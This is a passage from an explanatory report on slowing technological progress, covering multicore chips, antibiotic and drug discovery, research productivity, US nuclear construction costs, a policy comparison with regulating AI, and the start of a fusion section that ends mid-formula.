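S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

S is the speed-up, n is the number of cores, and p is the share of the original running time that the program can spread across them.

If a program takes 100 minutes on one core and 90 minutes of that work can be divided among cores, ten cores do the divisible part in 9 minutes. The rest still takes 10, so the program finishes in 19 minutes, 5.3 times as fast as on one core. A hundred cores would take 10.9 minutes, and no number of cores can bring the time below 10. A single core ten times as fast would finish in 10 minutes without dividing the work.

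The law assumes the task stays the same size, but often it does not. Weather forecasters who get a bigger computer tend to run a more detailed model rather than finish the old one sooner. The extra detail is mostly work that can be divided among cores, so p rises and the additional cores help more than the example suggests.

### How much single programs slowed down

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a single core carries out in order, so single-thread performance is the best measure of what happened to programs that cannot use several cores. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote a standard textbook on processor design, track it with a set of test programs called SPEC. The first three rows below come from their chart, as shown in course slides from Simon Fraser University.

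| Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| To about 2003 | 52% | 20 months |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| From 2011 | 12% | 6 years |
| 2017 alone | 3% | 23 years |

The last row is a figure from a talk by Patterson, quoted in Slashdot's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018). It covers one year and is weak evidence of the trend since.

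People who measured the slowdown got different results. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, mentions that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted that single-threaded performance would grow 19% a year after 2004 and later put the actual figure nearer 5%. Part of the difference probably comes from the test programs. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, attributes most of the recent gains on the SPEC benchmarks to compilers, the software that translates a programmer's code for the chip, which now automatically spread some of the work across cores. If so, SPEC results overstate how much individual cores have improved.

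On any of these estimates, growth in single-thread performance slowed but did not stop. Designers still got more work out of each clock cycle, for example by enlarging on-chip memories and better predicting which instruction would come next. But this was inefficient, since doubling a core's transistors raised its performance by only about 50%.

### Who gained, and what it cost

This is a **shift of measure**, in which developers stop improving one quantity and work on another. Aircraft makers made a similar shift from increasing speed to reducing fuel burn, but their passengers did not arrive any sooner. Computer users did better because clock speed had only been a means of getting more calculations per second, which multicore chips and graphics processors continued to provide. Someone who tracked only clock speed would have concluded that progress in computing ended in 2004, while transistor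 counts showed no sign of the change.

Extra cores most helped work that splits into many independent pieces, such as graphics, scientific simulation and neural networks. They also helped websites, because a server can handle each visitor's request on a different core. Work in which each step needs the result of the last one gained much less. Web browsers were a familiar example for years. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* points out that the part of Chrome that runs a page's JavaScript uses a single thread, so more cores do not make one page load instantly.

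Old software also missed out on the gains from multiple cores. Until 2004, most programs ran faster on each new computer without any changes to their code. Herb Sutter, a software engineer, called this a free lunch and announced its end in *The Free Lunch Is Over*. To benefit from several cores, programmers had to find the parts of a program that could run at the same time and then rewrite it. This is difficult because two threads that change the same data at the wrong moment can cause an error that appears once in a thousand runs and disappears when someone tries to find it.

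The next step, designing chips for a single kind of task, raises the cost again. Hennessy and Patterson, in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, expect such specialised hardware to lead future progress. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that a climate supercomputer with custom chips would need 2.5 megawatts, while one of equal performance with general-purpose processors would need 179 megawatts. But in 2011 the National Research Council put the cost of designing one custom chip at $20–50 million, which only a large market can repay.

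In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues look for further gains in better software, algorithms and chip design. They do not expect a return to the steady improvement of the clock-speed years. They write that these gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", because engineers have to find each one separately and it may help only a few kinds of program.

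## Antibiotics and drug discovery: when each advance takes more research

Antibiotic discovery slowed because researchers found the common antibiotics first, and each one after that took more searching. There was no physical limit comparable to the sound barrier or a chip's heat limit.

### How soil screening worked

Most antibiotics are chemicals that microbes make. In 1937 Selman Waksman, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, noticed that actinomycetes, a group of soil bacteria, stopped other bacteria from growing. Two years later he began to search them systematically for antibiotics.

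His team spread diluted soil on plates of agar, a nutrient jelly, so that single microbes grew into separate colonies. They then poured on a second layer of agar containing the bacterium they wanted to kill. A clear ring around a colony meant it was releasing something that stopped the target from growing. The team grew that microbe in liquid and diluted the liquid step by step to see how little still worked. Chemists then purified the active substance and checked whether it was poisonous to animals.

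Waksman's screening method was cheap, and nobody had to understand how an antibiotic worked to find one. In 1943 it yielded streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis. According to the review *Antibiotic Discovery*, Waksman's programme screened well over 10,000 strains, and more than 90% of the antibiotics in clinical use come from actinomycetes. Waksman and lawyers from the drug company Merck persuaded the US authorities to allow patents on purified natural products, which gave other companies a reason to copy him.

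### Why it kept finding the same drugs

If a share f of soil strains makes an antibiotic, a laboratory has to test about 1/f strains to find it. Richard Baltz, a microbiologist who worked at Eli Lilly, estimated that about 1 in 100 actinomycetes makes streptomycin but only about 1 in 10 million makes daptomycin, which was discovered much later. A company that tests enough strains to expect one source of daptomycin will also find streptomycin about 100,000 times. Each of those streptomycin strains produces a clear ring, and someone has to work out that the chemical causing it is already known.

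The plates could also detect only bacteria that grew quickly in the laboratory and constantly made large amounts of antibiotic, as *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery* explains. Companies had exhausted what this method could find, which was only part of what soil contains.

The table lists the main classes of antibiotic (families of related molecules) by the decade researchers discovered the first member of each. It includes only classes that reached patients and leaves out drugs used only against tuberculosis.

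| Decade | New classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | Aminoglycosides (streptomycin), bacitracin, cephalosporins, chloramphenicol, nitrofurans, polymyxins, tetracyclines | 7 |
| 1950s | Glycopeptides, macrolides, nitroimidazoles, pleuromutilins, rifamycins, streptogramins | 6 |
| 1960s | Fosfomycin, fusidic acid, lincosamides, quinolones, trimethoprim | 5 |
| 1970s | Carbapenems, fidaxomicin, mupirocin | 3 |
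| 1980s | Lipopeptides (daptomycin), monobactams, oxazolidinones | 3 |
| 1990s | None | 0 |
| 2000s | The classes of gepotidacin and zoliflodacin | 2 |

The exact numbers depend on what counts as a class. A stricter count would drop cephalosporins, carbapenems and monobactams, for example, because they are chemical relatives of penicillin. Historians also disagree about when the boom ended. Many say it ended in the 1960s, but *Diversity, Ecology, and Prevalence of Antimicrobials in Nature* extends it to 1980 and treats the carbapenems, found in 1976, as the last big discovery from soil.

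Anyone counting approvals would have noticed the drought much later. Daptomycin reached patients in 2003 and fidaxomicin in 2011, decades after their discovery. Companies also kept launching altered versions of old antibiotics, which often worked against bacteria that had become resistant to the originals. *Cytosine Base Editor-Mediated Multiplex Genome Editing to Accelerate Discovery of Novel Antibiotics* reports that most of the antibiotics approved recently are still of this kind.

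### Weak sales

New antibiotics also earn little. Patients take them for a week or two, whereas someone with high blood pressure may take pills for life. Old antibiotics are cheap and usually still work, and doctors hold new ones in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to them. The American company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in June 2018, sold less than $1 million worth of it that year, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

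But the scientific difficulty came first. Between 1995 and 2001, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline ran 70 large screening campaigns for new antibiotics, mostly looking for chemicals to block a particular bacterial protein. Only five gave a promising starting compound, as David Payne and his co-workers reported in *Drugs for Bad Bugs* (2007). Lack of money cannot explain that result, because the company was paying for the search, but weak sales better explain why so few companies have tried again.

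Britain's health service has tried to fix the second problem since 2022 by paying a fixed yearly fee for certain antibiotics, no matter how little doctors use them.

### An attempted restart with AI

In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and his co-workers at MIT tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results. They used the network to rank about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. To avoid rediscovery, they looked for high-scoring molecules that were structurally different from known antibiotics. One of these was halicin, which other researchers had studied as a diabetes treatment.

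In 2023 researchers used a similar method to find abaucin, which works against a common hospital infection. In 2025 another MIT team reported two antibiotics that AI had designed from scratch. All four compounds worked in mice, but by the end of 2025 nobody had announced a human trial of any of them. Even a successful one would face the same weak market as Achaogen's drug.

### Eroom's law

The cost of discovery has risen for drugs in general, not only for antibiotics. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, and three co-workers calculated how many new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year per inflation-adjusted dollar that drug companies spent on research and development (R&D). That number had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled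 backwards.

Sixty years contain between six and seven such halvings, or a hundredfold fall. Scannell gives the same figure for the period to 2010 in a later essay for the OECD. The measure uses total spending, which includes the cost of every failed drug, so it does not require an estimate of what a single drug costs. It compares each year's approvals with the same year's spending, although a drug takes ten years or more to develop. Scannell and his co-workers found much the same trend when they allowed for a five-year delay.

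They proposed four causes:

- **The "better than the Beatles" problem.** A new drug has to beat all the good old ones, many of which are now cheap. Songwriters would have the same trouble if every new song had to be better than the Beatles and people could get the Beatles' records for nothing.
- **The cautious regulator.** Each drug scandal leads to stricter safety rules, and regulators rarely relax them afterwards.
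- **The tendency to throw money at it.** Companies that had done well from research hired more researchers, even when the extra people added little.
- **The bias towards basic research and brute force.** Companies came to prefer testing huge numbers of chemicals on isolated proteins over trying fewer chemicals in animals and patients, which may have predicted better what would work.

The first cause applies even if many drugs in nature remain undiscovered. It also applied in aviation, where each improvement to ordinary jets made a supersonic jet harder to justify.

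The fourth is the most surprising, because the tools of drug research were getting much cheaper at the time. Scannell notes that DNA sequencing had even greater efficiency gains than computer chips. He and Jim Bosley later calculated in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients can be worth more than testing ten times as many chemicals. AI that only makes screening faster may therefore help less than its speed suggests.

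Eroom's law has not held since about 2010. The FDA approved about 23 new drugs a year from 2001 to 2010 and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. Spending also grew, but *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which Scannell himself co-wrote, concluded that approvals per dollar had begun to rise. The paper credited better genetic evidence about which proteins to target, a move towards rare diseases, and more flexible regulators. Drugs for rare diseases need smaller trials but help fewer people, so part of the recovery comes from a change in the kind of drug companies develop.

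### Progress as productivity times effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same pattern across the American economy. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

This is true by definition, because research productivity means growth divided by effort. Bloom and his co-authors measured effort as R&D spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, so it represents the number of researchers the money could hire.

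Their best-known example is Moore's law:

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in transistors per chip | 35% | 35% |
| Research effort (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth per unit of effort | 35% | 1.9% |

Research effort grew by about 7% a year while transistor counts doubled roughly every two years, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. That increase is small enough to miss from one generation of chips to the next, but over 43 years it compounds to a factor of 18.

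Crops show a similar pattern. Research on better corn and soybean seeds grew about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept growing by only a percent or two a year. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific papers or clinical trials on each disease. Research productivity fell in every case, by a factor of 1.2 to 25. For new drugs as a whole, it fell elevenfold by 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold decline by 2014. They estimated that research effort across the economy has to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady.

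### Disputes over measurement

The chip result depends on how progress is measured. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the same data can show research productivity rising 64,000-fold. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort. Productivity falls only if progress is measured by the percentage increase in transistors instead of the number added.

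Bloom and his co-authors measured gains in life expectancy in fixed amounts rather than percentages, because life expectancy had risen in a fairly straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that if economists choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady, productivity has to fall whenever research grows. Crop yields also rose in straight lines, but Bloom and his co-authors measured those gains in percentages.

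This is a good reason not to compare rates of decline across fields. It matters less when asking whether a doubling trend can continue, and Bloom and his co-authors concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would have been a more accurate title for their paper.

The measure of effort is also rough, because chip companies' research budgets paid for faster clocks and, after 2004, multicore designs, as well as for fitting more transistors on a chip. Some of the eighteenfold increase therefore went to improvements that a transistor count leaves out.

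Another objection is that research can get harder in every existing field while new fields keep overall progress going. An economist studying vacuum tubes in 1940 might have found that they were getting harder to improve, but would have learned nothing about the transistor. Bloom and his co-authors accept this and answer it with figures for the whole economy. Guzey and his co-authors reject those figures because they are based on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and capital do not explain, which they consider a terrible measure of innovation.

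Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead. Over four decades, American firms obtained more patents per unit of research, and productivity grew faster at firms whose patenting grew faster. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined. Companies can patent trivial things, but an earlier version of the paper found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Antibiotics fit both accounts, since new ones are hard to find and hard to sell.

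### What happens when effort stops growing

Airliner speed and clock speed visibly flattened when they reached their limits. But when research gets harder, output can look healthy for decades because more people work on it every year. Each doubling of transistor counts became more expensive between 1971 and 2014, but the increase is visible only in research budgets, not in a chart of the counts.

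If chip companies had frozen their research effort in 2014 and each doubling had still needed 14% more work than the last, growth in transistor counts would have fallen from 35% a year to about 21% after ten years and 15% after twenty. By then, a doubling would take more than four and a half years. Growth would keep falling but never reach zero. This slowdown is milder than the one in the OECD's "slows" scenario, where each doubling takes 30% longer than the last.

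When each advance takes more research, progress comes close to a plateau only if effort shrinks or the method stops working. Both happened in antibiotic discovery. Soil screening turned up fewer and fewer new drugs, and then many of the companies that might have paid for a different method left the field.

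## Nuclear power: when rising costs stop construction

American utilities ordered 28 nuclear reactors in 1974 and only four in 1975. They placed their last order of that era in 1978. Their existing reactors worked, but new ones had become slow and expensive to build, and utilities needed less new power than they had expected.

The table uses figures from the *Annual Energy Review 2003* of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency.

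| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 | 13 |
| 1966–1970 | 88 | 0 | 20 |
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1990 | 0 | 68 | 112 |
| 1991–2003 | 0 | 3 | 104 |
| **Total** | **259** | **124** | |

U.S. utilities completed only about half of the reactors they ordered. According to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998), they cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Older orders kept builders busy through the 1980s, so the number of working reactors peaked twelve years after the last order. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports that no new construction began between 1977 and 2013.

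Adoption of nuclear power stalled during that gap, but the performance of existing reactors improved. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011*, the capacity factor (the electricity that plants produce as a share of what they could produce at full power all year) rose from 54% in 1973 to 91% in 2010. The 104 reactors of 2010 produced 40% more electricity than the 112 reactors of 1990.

Hardly any energy policymakers around 1970 expected rising costs to stop nuclear construction. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000. In 1974 an official report still concluded that nuclear plants could compete with coal even if their capital cost rose by 40% (American Nuclear Society, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*), but the cost rose severalfold.

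### How the costs rose

In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold 14 "turnkey" plants, complete power stations at a fixed price, and both companies lost heavily on them. The low prices led many utilities to underestimate what a nuclear plant cost, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) explains. Utilities then ordered plants without a fixed price, and placed most of their orders before anyone knew what the earliest commercial plants cost to build and run.

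The reactors were also getting bigger. Early demonstration plants produced a couple of hundred megawatts at most, the turnkey plants 600 to 800, and the typical plant of the 1970s about 1,000. Designers expected larger reactors to be cheaper per unit of power, but they had little operating experience at any of these sizes.

Safety rules changed as engineers learned more about how reactors could fail. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Some of the new rules corrected serious oversights. For example, designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. The industry's trade group estimated that the changes of the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed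 per unit of capacity and tripled the design work.

Many of the rules applied to plants already half built. Crews tore out finished work and redid it, and one change could force others in neighbouring systems. Interviews with construction workers in 1980 found that each lost about 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 hours redoing work.

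American nuclear plants that opened in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months to build. By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026).

### What a delay costs

A utility borrows money as it builds and earns nothing until the plant opens, so interest accumulates on everything it has spent. Engineers call the cost without that interest the **overnight cost**, as if the plant went up in a single night. If spending is even over the construction period, the total is:

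Total = C × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + r))

C is the overnight cost, r is the annual interest rate, and T is the building time in years. For a reactor with an overnight cost of $4 billion, the formula gives:

| Building time | Interest at 5% a year | Interest at 10% a year | Total cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 10 years | $1.2 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
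| 15 years | $1.9 billion | $4.9 billion | $8.9 billion |

At 10% interest, stretching construction from five years to fifteen raises the total cost of a nuclear plant by nearly three-quarters, even if the plant needs no extra concrete or labour. In practice, a delay also means paying staff for longer and risking another change in the rules.

In these examples, interest makes up 12% to 55% of the total. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, quotes a similar range of 12% to 54%, along with an average of 46% for American reactors.

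Long building times also forced utilities to forecast demand further ahead. Demand growth fell from 7% a year to between 1% and 2% in the 1970s, according to *Abridged history of reactor and fuel cycle technologies development*. Over ten years, demand almost doubles at 7% a year but grows by only about a fifth at 2%. A utility that planned for 7% growth and got 2% would end up with about 60% more capacity than it needed, and cancelling a reactor was often the cheapest option.

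### What the cost studies found

Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, calculated the cost of electricity from each of 99 American reactors, including construction, fuel and operation. The reactors took nine years to build on average. Some cost forecasts for the next generation of plants were so far below the historical median that Koomey and Hultman thought they needed special justification.

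Construction costs also rose in France, which had seemed the country most likely to avoid the American problems. Its single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered reactors in large batches and refused to change a design in the middle of a series. The country's 58 reactors came to supply nearly 80% of its electricity. *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (Grubler, 2009) estimates that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation. The early 900-megawatt reactors took a little over five years to build, and the last four, at 1,500 megawatts, took more than ten.

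Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, so he inferred them from the programme's annual spending. Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque later used figures from the French state auditor and found a smaller increase (*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*). They also found that costs fell when EDF built the same size and type of reactor repeatedly, so part of the French increase came from moving to new designs. The auditor's figures are also disputed, because they leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs.

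Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, widened the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently get more expensive. Their main evidence was South Korea, where costs had fallen.

*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objected that overnight costs leave out the cost of delays, and that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era. The Korean figures came from the national utility, and nobody had audited them independently. In a second reply, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that the original paper gave the number of Korean reactors as 24, 26 and 28 in different places, and they suspected that some of the reported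 costs were estimates for unfinished plants. Of the 180 reactors in their own data, more than 97% had gone over budget, and the median overrun was 65%.

In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip answered that the critics had confused whether reactors get more expensive over time with whether each one exceeds its budget. They are right that these differ, since an industry could keep its costs level for decades and still go over budget on every reactor. But a utility choosing what to build also has to pay the interest and the overruns, so overnight costs are a poor guide to why orders stopped.

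*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) calculates a learning rate for American nuclear plants, the percentage by which cost falls each time an industry doubles the total capacity it has built. Forecasters usually assume a nuclear learning rate of 1% to 10%. For 107 American plants, the actual rate was −115%, so cost more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Even among plants built to the same standard design, the first was the cheapest in three of the four designs examined.

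Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase in construction costs came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, even though the modelled reactor design stayed the same. Some of these costs came from meeting new safety rules, and some from mismanagement. At six plants, workers blamed 27% of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. The Institute for Progress applies that 30% to whole plants between 1976 and 1988. But the figure covers only one building, whose direct costs are just 3–4% of the total, so the share for whole plants could be higher or lower.

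### Countries that kept building

The table compares construction costs per kilowatt in five countries. All figures except Grubler's for France come from Pielke. The French figures include interest and the others do not, so changes within each country are more informative than differences between countries.

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly $11,000 (completed after 1979) |
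| France | 4,200 francs (1974) | 14,500 francs (1990s) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (started by the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (started 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | $3,500 (started 1972) | $1,690 (started 1997), then $1,760–2,060 |
| China | $5,180 (started 1987) | about $1,300 (most recent) |

South Korea chose a standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly through a single company. China began with imported French reactors and gradually replaced foreign parts with Chinese ones, which cost about half as much.

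Independent auditors have not verified most of the Asian cost figures. Construction times are easier to check, and Eash-Gates and colleagues note that China, Japan and South Korea have all built reactors faster than the world median since 1990. So even if the reported costs are too low, these countries avoided the very long delays that ruined many American projects.

### Regulation, management or weak demand?

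In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made nuclear construction in the United States slower and more expensive, and popular accounts often blame it for ending that construction. Pielke cites a comparison by Lovering and colleagues in which reactors under construction at the time had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Some of the difference would have appeared without the accident, because those reactors were also newer and larger, and costs were already rising.

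Orders collapsed four years before the accident, so it can't have been the original cause. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of all cancellations also came before it.

Regulation had been raising American costs since the early 1970s. One study from 1980, cited by the Institute for Progress, attributed to it a 176% increase in the cost of a plant between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. But in France, where rules were stable and regulators were close to the industry, Grubler still found that costs rose about 3.5-fold. He attributed most of that rise to bigger reactors and a wish for French designs and components. American regulation helps explain why costs rose so much more in the United States than in France, but costs could rise substantially without it.

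Management explains some of the wide variation in construction time and cost between American plants. St. Lucie 2 in Florida opened in 1983 after six years of construction, under the same national rules as plants that took twice as long. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* puts the plant's cost at $3,100 per kilowatt, less than a third of the cost of the most expensive plants.

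France is also the best test of whether weak demand can stop construction. In 1973 its planners expected the country to use 750 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430 billion. EDF had been ordering five or six reactors a year, and by the early 1980s it had far too much capacity on the way. So it cut its orders to about two a year and then stopped, though no accident or hostile regulator forced it to.

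Therefore, weak demand probably best explains why American orders stopped when they did. Rising costs explain why utilities abandoned so many reactors they had already started, and why they did not order more when they needed new generating capacity again.

### The restart

The United States began building reactors again in 2013, two at the VC Summer plant in South Carolina and two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners of the VC Summer reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Vogtle 3 and 4 entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost about $35 billion instead of the $14 billion first planned.

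Pielke puts the Vogtle reactors' overnight cost, which excludes financing, at $10,800 per kilowatt. This implies that financing made up nearly a third of the total cost. An industry-funded study from 2007, described in Nuclear Engineering International's *Power market developments*, projected that new reactors would cost $2,950 per kilowatt. Adjusted for inflation, Vogtle's overnight cost was about two and a half times that.

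The long gap was partly to blame, because experienced builders had retired and suppliers had left the business. According to a government review that Pielke cites, 40–80% of some components at Vogtle failed their tests and had to be reworked. Large prefabricated sections arrived late and incomplete, and construction began before the engineering was ready. At Vogtle and VC Summer, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate used in the industry's cost guidelines.

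Vogtle 4 was cheaper and went more smoothly than Vogtle 3, so the builders learned from experience. The review estimated that suppliers would need firm orders for five to ten identical reactors before investing in new factories. In October 2025 the US government and the owners of Westinghouse announced a plan to finance at least $80 billion of new reactors, but it did not include orders from utilities. At Vogtle's prices, $80 billion would pay for four or five reactors.

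Reopening old plants is quicker than building new ones. In August 2025 regulators cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had closed in 2022, to load fuel again. Much of the new interest comes from technology companies that need electricity for data centres. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019. Google made a similar deal in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which is due to reopen in 2029. These deals address the weak demand that helped end the first boom. But few closed plants are in good enough condition to reopen, and workers don't learn how to build a new plant by repairing an old one.

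As of June 2026, the two Vogtle units were the only reactors that American builders had both started and finished since the 1970s. Nuclear output in the United States had been flat for almost twenty years, while China's had grown to 62% of the American level. Pielke thinks China could overtake the United States in capacity within a decade.

### Could regulation hold back AI in the same way?

Some people who favour slowing AI development use nuclear power as a precedent. No American reactor started after 1978 opened until 2023. This happened without a war or an economic collapse, and the economy grew while other technologies kept improving. On this view, safety rules for AI could likewise accumulate until building more powerful systems is no longer profitable, while the rest of society carries on. Enforcement might even be easier for AI, because developers need huge numbers of advanced chips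 and only a few companies can make them.

Ordinary courts, agencies and utility companies were enough to stop reactor construction for 36 years, without a national ban. This is good evidence against the claim that only a world government or a police state could hold a technology back for decades.

Regulation was only part of the reason reactor construction stopped. It raised the cost of reactors when utilities already had less need for them and could buy coal and gas plants instead. If demand for AI keeps growing, developers will have more reason to pay for compliance or move elsewhere. The training pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 are weak evidence of how developers would respond to regulation, since the companies chose to pause.

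Delay would also affect AI training differently from nuclear construction. By the formula above, a project that spends its money evenly over six months at a 10% interest rate pays only 2.4% in interest. A year's delay to a training run would hurt a developer mainly by leaving chips idle and letting competitors gain ground. Data centres take longer to build, so they are more exposed to the interest costs that nuclear plants faced, but their owners can use them for other work if one AI project fails.

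American rules also did not stop construction in China or South Korea. Countries can share electricity only as far as power lines reach, but a company can copy a finished AI model to another continent in hours. If a country stopped developing AI, its citizens could still use foreign systems unless it also restricted access to them. Chip controls might slow foreign developers too, but we can't tell from the history of nuclear regulation.

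Such a stall would also leave existing AI systems in place. American utilities got far more electricity out of their old reactors while building almost no new ones, and companies could similarly find better uses for existing models. People worried about more powerful future systems might welcome that outcome, but it would do much less to address concerns about the models already in use.

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, argues that society lost substantial benefits by not building more nuclear plants, because they would have replaced fossil fuels. Other power stations still supplied electricity. How well society would do without more advanced AI depends on whether people have comparable substitutes for what those systems would have done.

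## Fusion: when the delivery date keeps moving

In 1968 the fusion researcher David Rose predicted that full-scale development of fusion power could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. On that schedule, fusion would have reached the grid by around 2003, but no fusion plant has supplied a grid yet.

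Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at very high temperatures. At those temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons.

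### The Lawson criterion

In 1955 John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out how hot, dense and well insulated a plasma must be to produce useful energy. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend his calculation to include heat leaking from the plasma. The neutrons escape, so only the helium nuclei heat the fuel. A plasma reaches ignition, meaning it stays hot without outside help, when that heating matches its losses:

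¼n²⟨σv⟩E = Cn²√T + 3nT/τ

The left side is the heating in each cubic metre. It depends on the number of nuclei n, how readily they react (⟨σv⟩), and the energy E of each helium nucleus. The first term on the right is the energy lost as radiation, where C is a constant and T is the temperature. The second is the heat that leaks out. The plasma contains 3nT of heat, and τ, the energy confinement time, is how long it would take to lose that much at the current rate. Rearranging gives:

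nτ = 3T / (¼⟨σv⟩E − C√T)

Below about 50 million °C, the plasma loses more energy to radiation than it gains from the helium that fusion produces, so it cannot ignite at any density. Above that temperature, the required product of density and confinement time (nτ) depends only on temperature.

Multiplying nτ by T gives the **triple product**, the usual single measure of progress in fusion. Physicists give T in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each equal to about 11.6 million °C. An ideal plasma at 14 keV needs a triple product of 460 × 10¹⁸ keV seconds per cubic metre to release as much energy as it absorbs, and 2,900 × 10¹⁸ to ignite. At a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, these thresholds require confinement times of about 0.3 and 2 seconds.

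A fusion machine can make up for low density with a long confinement time, and vice versa. Tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped, use magnetic fields to hold a very thin plasma for a long time. Laser machines crush a fuel pellet to very high density for about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

The confinement time is how long a plasma holds its heat, not how long the plasma lasts. The French tokamak WEST kept a plasma going for 22 minutes in February 2025, but the plasma's heat leaked away in well under a second and had to be replaced constantly. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a design sometimes overstate its triple product by confusing the two times.

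### Three kinds of energy gain

Energy gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in. Its value depends heavily on where the input energy is measured. In April 2025, a shot at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, released 8.6 megajoules (MJ), the laboratory's best published result as of August 2025.

| Energy put in | Amount | Gain |
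|---|---|---|
| Absorbed by the fuel | about 0.02 MJ | about 400 |
| Laser light | 2.1 MJ | 4.1 |
| Electricity from the grid | about 300 MJ | about 0.03 |

The first row assumes that about 1% of the laser energy reaches the fuel, in line with Wurzel and Hsu's estimates for an earlier shot. The second row is what news reports usually mean by "breakeven". NIF produces no electricity, and a power station that turned 40% of the fusion energy into electricity would recover only about 1% of what the facility drew from the grid.

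For a plant that powers its own heating system, the electricity left over for each unit it uses is:

net electricity = a × b × (Q + 1) − 1

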